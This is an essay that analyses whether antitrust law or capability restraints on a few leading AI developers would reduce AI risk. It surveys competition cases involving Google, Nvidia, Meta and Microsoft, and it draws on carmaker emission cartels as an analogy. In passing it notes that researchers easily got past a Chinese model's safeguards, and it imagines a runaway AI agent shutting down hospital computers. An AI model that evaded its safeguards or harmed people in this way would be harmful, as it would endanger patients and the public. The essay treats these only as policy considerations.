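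One developer's actions can also change the risk at another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. Once someone publishes a capable model without effective safeguards, a hacker whom Claude refuses to help can use that model instead. The chance of misuse then depends less on the number of developers than on whether any of them has released such a model. Restraining the leaders could also change what followers do, which could cancel the benefit of the restraint or add to it.

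### Where the customers and money would go

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a common objection that pressuring AI companies mostly discourages the careful ones and lets reckless ones develop advanced AI first. If Anthropic could not sell its best model, some of its customers would buy from a competitor. Researchers who wanted to work on the largest systems might change employers, and investors might follow them.

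In the example with risky leaders, each follower's risk would have to roughly quadruple, from 0.2 to about 0.8 percent, to cancel the benefit of halving the leaders' risk. If all eight developers started at 1 percent, a rise to 1.3 percent at each of the five unrestrained developers would be enough. Displacement is therefore a much stronger objection when the danger is hacking than when it is something only the leaders can cause.

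American officials worry most that restraints would push AI development to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. AI developers also fear falling behind if they slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

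Chinese developers take some precautions. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Fasano and colleagues got past those safeguards easily, so a customer who moved from Claude to GLM-5.3 would still be moving to a less protected model.

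Rules that apply only to large companies can cause displacement within the United States too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses a bill with this problem in *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Whether it covers a model depends on the revenue that model has already earned, so a new model starts out exempt, although he considers a model's first day the most dangerous. The bill also exempts open-weight models, because nobody can shut down every copy. He expects the drafters to fix the revenue test, but a developer could still avoid the requirement by publishing a model's weights.

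### Followers would have less to copy

Slowing the leading firms could also slow their followers, because a follower that relies on distillation needs the leader to produce models worth copying. Anthropic argues in its July 2026 position on open-weight models that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't bring them level with it or past it.

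Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks this was true until early 2026 but no longer always holds. His example is GLM-5.1, an earlier model that Z.ai allegedly copied from a leader's model but that beat the original on some hacking tests. This means that followers add something of their own, though winning a few tests doesn't make GLM-5.1 better overall.

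A restraint on the leading firms would work for longer if their followers' progress depended more on theirs. Suppose a leader and a follower each advance by one unit of capability a month, and the follower is four units behind. A government then halves the leader's speed. If the follower does not depend on the leader, it catches up in eight months. If half its progress depends on the leader's, it slows to three-quarters of a unit a month and catches up in 16 months. If all its progress depends on the leader's, it slows to half a unit a month, the same speed as the leader, and never catches up.

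*America First*, an August 2026 essay, discusses researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what explains Moonshot's success and concludes that pacing American developers would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too. It notes that Leech's confidence in his numbers is unclear, so the real situation could be closer to the eight-month case than the 16-month one.

Delaying releases would quickly reduce this copying, but it would do less to prevent loss of control, since the company could still use the unreleased model for research. *America First* notes that slower public releases need not slow progress inside the company by much. A rule meant to prevent both dangers would have to cover what developers do with their models internally.

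### How much time a restraint would buy

Supporters of restraining a few firms can reply that it is worthwhile as long as those firms hold most of the compute. If the most dangerous systems need enormous data centres, a government has few sites to watch and other developers can't quickly take the leaders' place. Pukar Hamal, head of the software company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that American companies have the most chips and data "so far" (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

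In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. A lead would reduce the risk of an accident only if the leaders used some of it to slow down. With an 18-month lead, for example, a company could spend an extra year on safety and still be six months ahead.

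But the time for restraining only a few firms may be short. Anthropic says the chance to secure such a lead may not last long. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that monitoring large computing clusters may not be enough if AI eventually lets individuals cause great harm.

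A few months can still be valuable if people use them well. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Later open-weight models can't exploit the flaws that those defenders fixed. A few months helps less against biological threats, because developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than updating a program. For loss of control, the benefit depends on what safety researchers learn during the delay. If they learn nothing useful, halving the leaders' speed may only postpone the danger.

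Agreement between governments could extend the window. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", since the models spread across borders and no single developer can control them. China has a reason to cooperate, because criminals can use a Chinese open-weight model against Chinese companies too.

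### Restraining business conduct or restraining capability

Antitrust law mainly restrains how a company treats its customers and competitors. A court could cancel OpenAI's exclusive contracts or make Google share data, and either company could still train a more dangerous model. A restraint on capability limits what a developer may train, how fast it may advance, or what it may release.

People who want to limit a few firms for the sake of safety usually need restraints on capability. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,324 AI company employees, asks for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it. Lower prices and fairer contracts would not provide those tools. The US government did restrain capability in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, but it used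 export controls, not antitrust law. The order did not stop Z.ai from announcing GLM-5.3 two months later.

Restraints on business conduct could still affect AI capability indirectly, but the direction is hard to predict. Narechania and Sitaraman expect antimonopoly measures to encourage innovation, while Goldstein and Salib fear they would discourage it. If Goldstein and Salib are right, these measures might slow AI down by accident, which some safety researchers would welcome. But the same measures could make it easier for developers behind the leaders to get chips and cloud computing, and so increase the number that can build a dangerous system.

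A break-up would delay the leading firm's work and add a competitor. Suppose a court split a leader into two firms, each with half its compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, each firm would start at most about eight months behind where the original would have been. The delay would be shorter if their computing budgets kept growing. After that, both firms could advance as fast as their parent had, and each would have a new rival.

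## What competition authorities have done about AI so far

Authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have examined many AI deals and products, but by early December 2026 none had publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of monopolization. They have mostly pursued companies that are powerful elsewhere in the industry, such as Nvidia in chips, Microsoft and Amazon in cloud computing, Google in search and Meta in messaging. Their orders so far help AI developers get data and reach customers, but none has visibly changed how many firms build frontier models or how carefully they build them.

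### Google's search monopoly

For years Google paid Apple, phone makers, browser companies and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default on their products. It paid them $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times its other search costs combined, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

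These contracts made Google the default for about half of American searches. Competitors therefore got less of the data they needed to improve their results, earned less from advertising and could not outbid Google for the next contract. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results.

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, because he did not find a strong enough link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance to justify a sale. He barred Google for six years from making exclusive deals to distribute Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, as MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports. Google can still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to choose a different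 one each year.

Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index, and data on what people search for and click. It must license its search results to them for five years. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and a smaller share each year after that, so it has a reason to build its own index.

AI companies can qualify for this help if they meet security and privacy standards and plan to compete in search. Generative AI was "hardly on the map" at the 2023 trial, in the government's words, but by the 2025 hearing Mehta saw chatbots as a potential threat to Google's search business. He didn't want Google to use the same kind of contracts to keep chatbots off phones and browsers.

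The rise of AI also made Mehta more lenient. The government had asked him to ban nearly all of Google's payments for default placement. He refused, mainly because a ban might hurt the companies that receive the money. He also found the payments easier to accept now that AI companies could afford to compete for the same placements. In its cross-appeal, the government argues that he should have considered harm to Google's partners only after asking whether competition could recover without a ban.

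Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole judgment. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes the company as arguing, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google also says that its partners were free to deal with other search engines and that AI products were never part of the case against it. The government replies that Google itself proposed applying the contract ban to AI.

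The Justice Department and Google both asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data sharing. The two sides disagree over whether the government is demanding more than he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

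If the remedies survive the appeal, chatbot makers could answer questions about recent events better without building an index as large as Google's. OpenAI, which might qualify for the shared data, has filed a brief in the appeal. But training a frontier model also takes chips and researchers, so companies that already build chatbots are the most likely to benefit. The order's security and privacy standards protect the shared data but do not cover what a model might do.

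### Investments by cloud companies

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published their report a year later.

The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to some of their partners' revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and for other start-ups to get computing power and engineers. The cloud companies could also learn sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law, and their report contained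 no orders.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the same partnerships amounted to mergers. It could review a deal if the investor gained at least "material influence" over the other company and the deal was large enough. At the time, a deal was generally large enough if the target had more than £70 million in British sales, or if the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in Britain.

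The CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for 15 months, from December 2023 to March 2025. It thought Microsoft had materially influenced OpenAI since 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained control. This seemed possible after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft helped to bring him back. The CMA concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI and that the CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership. It added that this decision did not mean the partnership was harmless.

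The CMA concluded that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic were both outside its powers. In September 2024, after a five-month review, it found that Anthropic's British sales were too low and its combined market share with Amazon was too small. In November, after a four-month review, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

The Amazon decision illustrates the gap between a developer's market size and its capability. Anthropic was already one of the world's leading AI developers, but it was too small in Britain for merger law to apply. A developer could in principle build the world's most dangerous model before its British revenue reached the £70 million threshold.

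### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid to license its technology, but did not buy the company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. American companies must notify antitrust agencies before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't either.

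The CMA took a broader view of the Inflection deal. It decided that a team and its know-how could amount to a business, so Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger. It still cleared the deal in September 2024, after about four months, because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and its models were not strong competitors to Microsoft's.

Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine the same deal. They withdrew their requests that September, after the EU's highest court limited which small deals national authorities could refer to the Commission.

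Inflection is the clearest case in the record of an independent developer dropping out, and it was one of the 12 developers that Epoch AI counted above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The CMA had to decide whether customers would lose an important alternative, and it reasonably concluded that they would not. The effect on the number of organisations that can build powerful models is less clear, because Microsoft used its new team to start building its own models.

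The largest such deal is Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

The department could still challenge such a deal, but undoing it would be difficult. A court could cancel the licence but could not order engineers to return to their old employer.

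### Nvidia and Arm

The questions about Groq are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia, which the Justice Department began under President Biden. According to a Chinese news report, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Such an offer would be a form of tying. Officials have also looked at Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, SchedMD and Run:ai. France is separately investigating Nvidia.

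In October 2026 the department was also asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, announced on September 3. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million open models and is used by over 18 million developers, according to the Taiwanese report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). One concern, Stan reports, is that Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Another is that it could use the platform against its rivals. By October 29 the department had not publicly made a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review.

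Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would not change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the chip market, because Hugging Face doesn't make chips. The department would instead have to show how Nvidia could use the platform against its competitors, perhaps by making models easier to run on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's. Nvidia promises to keep the platform open to other chip and cloud companies, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

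Hugging Face mainly distributes models that other organisations train, so blocking the purchase would not directly change the number of frontier developers. Blocking it could affect how those models spread, because the platform's owner decides which ones to promote or remove.

Some have called for the European Commission to investigate too, but it normally reviews only deals between companies with large sales, and Hugging Face's sales may be too small. The Commission faced the same problem in 2024, when Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, whose software divides computing work among AI chips. Italy's competition authority, which can choose to review some small deals, referred that one to the Commission. The Commission approved it without conditions in December 2024, eight months after it was announced.

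Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the Commission should not have accepted the referral. The EU's General Court is due to rule on December 16, 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to examine purchases of AI start-ups that have valuable technology but little revenue.

The FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, whose processor designs are used in most of the world's phones and many data-centre chips. Qualcomm complained to several authorities in 2025 that Arm was restricting access to its technology.

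The FTC had already acted to protect access to Arm's designs in December 2021, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying the company for $40 billion. It argued that Nvidia could withhold the designs from competing chip makers or learn those competitors' plans. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, 17 months after announcing it. The suit kept Arm an independent supplier to the chip industry, which may have made it easier for companies such as Amazon and Google to design alternatives to Nvidia's chips. But nobody can say how many AI developers there would be if the purchase had gone through.

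### Meta and rival chatbots in WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for businesses using WhatsApp that would keep out general-purpose AI assistants other than its own. That December the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was abusing its dominance under Article 102 by using its strong position in messaging to get ahead in AI assistants. Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee was too high for them to survive.

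On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while the investigation continued. Meta had five working days to comply, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta could face fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue for disobeying it.

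The Commission has rarely used such interim orders. To issue one, it needs preliminary evidence of a violation and must show that waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm. Teresa Ribera, who leads its competition work, argued that AI markets move so fast that competitors might have to leave before the investigation ended. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes how the Commission, in its full decision, rejected Meta's arguments that chatbots did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out.

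Meta is appealing the Commission's decision. It complains that the decision lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid service for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. This is a fair point, though smaller chatbot makers benefit too.

The evidence that Meta could dominate AI assistants this way is weak so far. Its assistant was built into WhatsApp but had less than 1 percent of the chatbot market in January 2026, by the ICLE figure. But the ban on existing competitors took effect only that month, so the figure shows little about what would have happened after a few years without them.

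Britain has since started a similar investigation (Euronews, *UK launches investigation into Meta’s AI dominance on WhatsApp*, 2026). The European order gives people more choice of assistant within WhatsApp, but it does not make models easier to train or require the assistants to be safe.

### Which companies the authorities have pursued

The table groups the main matters by the part of the industry where the authority suspected a company had too much power. Months are counted from the first public step to the outcome.

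| Source of power | Matter | Legal basis | Outcome by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's purchase of Arm (FTC) | Merger law | Nvidia gave up | 17 months |
| Chips | Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai (EU) | Merger law | Approved; court ruling due | 8 months to approval |
| Chips | Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face (Justice Department) | Merger law | Still open | 3 months so far |
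| Chips | Nvidia's sales practices and Groq deal (Justice Department) | Monopolization and merger law | Still open | At least 22 months so far |
| Chips | Arm (FTC, reported) | Not public | Still open | Unknown |
| Cloud | Three partnerships with AI developers (FTC) | Industry study | Report only | 12 months |
| Cloud | Microsoft and OpenAI (CMA) | Merger law | No power to review | 15 months |
| Cloud | Amazon and Anthropic (CMA) | Merger law | No power to review | 5 months |
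| Cloud | Google and Anthropic (CMA) | Merger law | No power to review | 4 months |
| Cloud and software | Microsoft and Inflection (CMA) | Merger law | Approved | 4 months |
| Search | Google's default contracts (Justice Department) | Monopolization | Contract ban and data sharing; appeal pending | 59 months to remedies |
| Messaging | Meta's WhatsApp terms (EU) | Abuse of dominance | Temporary order; investigation continues | 6 months to order |

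OpenAI or Anthropic was a party to four of these matters, always as the company receiving an investment. The authorities were worried about what the investor might do with its influence. Two matters produced binding orders, against Google and Meta, and other AI developers are among the companies that benefit from them.

Google is harder to classify because it is both a search company and one of the three leading model developers. Mehta's order restricts how Google distributes Gemini, but not how it trains Gemini or how capable Gemini can be. Britain's CMA made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it decided that Google's position in search was strong enough for special rules. The decision covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant.

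In December 2025, the EU opened an investigation that deals more directly with how developers make their models. The Commission is investigating whether Google uses material from publishers and YouTube creators for AI on unfair terms, which is similar to Jing's complaint. Even in this case, Google's power comes from its search engine and video platform.

Private plaintiffs have been more willing to sue developers. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, and *Buist v. Anthropic* concerns the alleged agreement to slow down. The FTC also has an inquiry into AI risks, but under consumer-protection law.

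Authorities may have focused on chips and platforms because market power is easier to prove there. Nvidia had an estimated 90 percent of its main market, and Google handled nearly 90 percent of American searches for years. The lead in AI models has changed hands repeatedly, so it is difficult to prove lasting monopoly power. The leading independent developers are also young companies, so the lack of cases against them doesn't mean that authorities have examined and approved their conduct.

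American courts have also been reluctant to break up technology companies. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell parts of its advertising business, although she had ruled that it held illegal monopolies there. She instead ordered Google to make its products work closely with its rivals' products. In *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026), the US Department of Justice presents this order as a victory. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found Google guilty and then let it keep its most dangerous competitive weapons.

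The government's three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, including Meta, have all failed, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial. Courts declined to break up Google even after finding that it held illegal monopolies, so they are unlikely to break up an AI developer that no authority has sued.

### Court time and model time

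When the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-3. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. Judge Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. GPT-6 came out within another 15 months, and the appeal is still pending.

The last column of the table measures the delay another way, by efficiency gains, using Epoch AI's estimate that training costs halve every eight months.

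| Step | Months since the case began | Number of 29-month generations | Fall in the cost of matching a given model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling that Google broke the law, August 2024 | 46 | 1.6 | 54-fold |
| Decision on Google's remedies, September 2025 | 59 | 2.0 | 166-fold |
| Google's appeal, December 2026 | 74 | 2.6 | About 610-fold |
| Temporary order against Meta, June 2026 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.7-fold |

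At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to match when the government sued Google would have cost about $600,000 to match when Mehta chose his remedies. The gap looks even wider in the products people buy. The OECD's turnover figure implies that an average model stays on the frontier of price and quality for 3.3 months, so the whole frontier could have turned over about 18 times over the same period.

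The Google case could still be useful despite its slow pace, because Google had been Apple's exclusive default since 2005 and was still by far the largest search engine when Mehta ruled. The delay also let him include in the remedy AI companies that had hardly existed as competitors when the government sued. But a monopolization case against the maker of the best model in 2026 might end when that model is several generations old and the company has lost its lead.

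The Commission moved much faster against Meta because it did not have to finish its investigation first. But this also means it might force a company to change its business and later find that the company had done nothing wrong.

Merger law can also work quickly, because delay hurts a company that is waiting to complete a purchase. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm about two months after the FTC sued. Google, by contrast, could keep collecting revenue from its contracts for almost five years while the courts decided what to do about them.

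## What monopoly law can and cannot do about AI safety

Antitrust law can protect the public when companies agree to hold back safety technology. American and European authorities have brought such cases against carmakers over equipment that cleans exhaust fumes. The law can do much less about a company that endangers the public on its own, even if it is a monopolist.

### Carmakers that agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

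The US government once encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce smog. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using this cooperation to delay the devices since as early as 1953, according to Time. The department alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices, and in buying patents from outside inventors. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on such devices. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but it also gives a company little to gain by inventing something first.

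The carmakers settled that October without paying a fine or admitting liability. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, according to the California federal court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Several states and cities, which wanted to claim triple damages, asked the court to insist on an admission of liability. The court refused because the carmakers would not have settled on those terms.

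According to ELR's summary, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The court later relaxed these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which still banned agreements to delay emission-control devices but let the companies do otherwise lawful research together and file joint statements with regulators. The judgment also required them to license the older shared patents to anyone, royalty-free.

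The European case concerned diesel cars that spray a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so, according to OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations*.

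In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million for agreeing not to do better than the legal limits on car emissions. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. The Commission reduced all the fines by 20 percent because it had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel, as the law firm Reed Smith (2021) explains. It did not decide whether the cars met the legal limits, according to a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer.

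AI developers could break the law in the same way. Suppose two of them can each build a monitor that catches 95 percent of attempts to use their models for hacking, but the monitor needs a lot of computing power. If they agree to use one that needs less computing power and catches 80 percent, neither loses customers to a safer rival. The German case suggests that this agreement would be illegal in Europe even if no law required a monitor.

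On the day of the fines, the Commission's competition department also sent a letter on *Case AT.40178* (2021) listing joint work that it would not challenge. The carmakers could develop dosing software together, standardise the opening of the AdBlue tank, and set minimum quality requirements that each company remained free to exceed. They could also prepare a common position on future legislation. AI developers could reasonably take this as encouragement to agree on a common format for incident reports or a minimum set of safety tests. They would risk breaking competition law if they agreed that nobody would test more than the minimum.

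### Safety as part of what customers buy

The diesel decision treated cleaner exhaust as a product characteristic on which carmakers should compete. Competition authorities can treat an AI model's safety the same way, because they count lower quality as a harm alongside higher prices. If a bank wants an agent that won't leak its customers' data, a developer that charges the same price for an agent more likely to leak it has made the product worse.

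This could matter most in merger cases. The federal merger guidelines warn against the loss of a "maverick", a company that disrupts the market and so makes it harder for the others to coordinate. A maverick often cuts prices, but it could also be a developer that publishes its test results and embarrasses its rivals into doing the same. If the leading developer had 35 percent of a highly concentrated market and wanted to buy a maverick with 5 percent, the concentration index would rise by 2 × 35 × 5 = 350 points, so the agencies would presume that the merger was illegal. If the maverick had only 1 percent, the index would rise by 70, and the agencies would have to prove by other means that customers would end up with less safe products. No agency has yet blocked an AI merger for this reason.

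Antitrust law can also keep markets open to companies that sell safety products. Some start-ups make software that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour, and a large developer might prefer customers to use its own. If a dominant developer made customers sign contracts that banned outside monitoring software, a court could cancel the contracts under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR would get less help from monopoly law. METR does not compete with OpenAI for customers, so denying it access would not exclude a competitor. A court that had found some other violation could order access as part of the remedy, but only if access would help restore competition.

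These uses of the law apply only to the kinds of safety that customers want and can recognise. An authority could plausibly show that hospitals would pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but would find it much harder to show that customers had lost protection against AI escaping human control.

### Lawful monopolies and lawful refusals

Under the Supreme Court's standard test, from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), growth from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" is not monopolization. Grinnell supplied burglar and fire alarms monitored from a central station, and together with its affiliates had 87 percent of the market. It lost because it had built that position partly by buying competitors and agreeing with others to stay out of each other's territory. Growth from a superior product is not monopolization under this test even if the product is dangerous.

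The Court went further in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), calling the ability to charge monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system" because it attracts companies that take risks and innovate. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A customer of one competitor complained that Verizon was filling the competitors' orders badly to drive their customers away. The Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act, partly because regulators were already dealing with the problem. Under a narrow exception, some monopolists can still be liable for ending a profitable arrangement to hurt a rival, but the Court described this exception as near the outer boundary of liability.

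*Trinko* leaves companies that build on someone else's AI model with little protection. Brookings, a Washington think tank that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft help fund, describes the problem in *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). The coding app Cursor relied largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude Code. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product, and Anthropic could interpret that ban to cover an app like Cursor.

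Anthropic has cut off several companies' access to Claude. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI itself, which had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 it blocked xAI. Google and OpenAI also limit how others can use their models to build competing ones.

Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market for AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those shares give a concentration index of at least 2,770, well above the threshold for high concentration. But none of the companies has half the market, so a court would probably not find that any of them has monopoly power. And if each decides separately to cut off competing apps, there is no agreement for section 1 to forbid, so a start-up could lose access to all three without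 any of them breaking antitrust law.

Brookings wants a rule against developers discriminating unreasonably between similar customers, which it thinks would take a new statute. It acknowledges that cutting a company off may not work at present, because an app can usually switch to another leading model or to a Chinese open-weight one. The ease of switching is reassuring for competition but less so for safety, since some of the open models have much weaker safeguards. The rule could also reduce safety if it made developers hesitate to cut off reckless customers, so it would need to count safety as a legitimate reason for refusing service.

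### Victims outside the market

In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court held that people who sue for damages under antitrust law must show "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, had bought failing bowling centres and kept them open. Competing centres complained that they would have earned more if the failing ones had closed. The Court ruled that antitrust law does not compensate companies for having to face more competition.

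A person hurt by an AI accident has a similar problem. If a runaway agent shuts down a hospital's computers, it injures the patients, who may never have bought anything from an AI company. They have not overpaid for a model or lost a choice between models. The government doesn't have to show a personal injury when it sues, but it still has to show harm to competition.

The private lawsuits over smog ran into this difficulty even though the alleged conspiracy was about pollution. Antitrust law could forbid the agreement, but it was a poor way to compensate people for dirty air. An appeals court ruled in 1973 that farmers with smog-damaged crops could not claim triple damages, because the conspiracy had not targeted their part of the economy. In another ruling in the same litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge wrote that the alleged violation was "not related to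 the purpose" of any antitrust law. The plaintiffs had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing the devices.

### Small developers, foreign developers and technical standards

A company can be careless without having any market power. Section 2 also forbids attempted monopolization, but under *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993) the plaintiff must show a "dangerous probability" that the company will gain monopoly power. A developer with 3 percent of the market poses no such danger, even if it skips its safety tests.

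Congress clarified in 1982 that American antitrust law covers imports and foreign conduct that directly and substantially affects American commerce, but such cases can be hard to win. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices and won a judgment of about $147 million in 2013. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed the case because it found that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate their prices. An American court that tried to control how a Chinese laboratory trains its models would probably face at least as much resistance. No court could recall a model's weights once people had downloaded them.

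Judges would also struggle to write good safety rules. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned that forcing companies to share with competitors would require courts "to act as central planners", a job it thought they were ill suited to do. Deciding how many attacks a model must withstand before release is at least as technical as setting a fair price for telephone lines, and the right answer may change with the next model. Courts can get expert help. The Microsoft settlement, for example, set up a committee of software experts, but its mandate was to monitor compliance with an order meant to restore competition, not to make Windows safer.

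### A dangerous release by a mid-sized developer

Suppose an American developer with 4 percent of the market publishes the weights of a model that lets unskilled people break into hospital networks. It acts alone, charges nothing and makes no false claims about safety. Antitrust law offers very little against it:

| Provision | What a case would need | What it could do here |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1; EU Article 101 | An agreement with another company | Nothing, because the developer acted alone |
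| Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopoly power, or a realistic chance of getting it | Nothing, because 4 percent is far too small |
| EU Article 102 | A dominant position | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Clayton Act, section 7 | A merger or acquisition | Affect who may buy the developer, but not what it releases |
| FTC Act, ban on unfair methods of competition | Conduct that tends to harm competition | Probably nothing, because a free model gives customers more choice |

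Larger competitors might complain that the developer is pricing its free model below cost to drive them out. Under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), they would have to show that the developer could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. The developer could hardly do this with 4 percent of the market and a model that anyone can copy. A competition authority might well welcome the release because it would push down other developers' prices.

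Merger law could hinder a safer outcome. Suppose a leading developer with 30 percent of a highly concentrated market offered to buy a rival with 4 percent and keep the rival's next model private. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, would rise by 2 × 30 × 4 = 240 points, and the antitrust agencies would presume that the purchase was illegal. The buyer could try to rebut that presumption, but arguing that the public would be safer with one fewer competitor would not be enough by itself.

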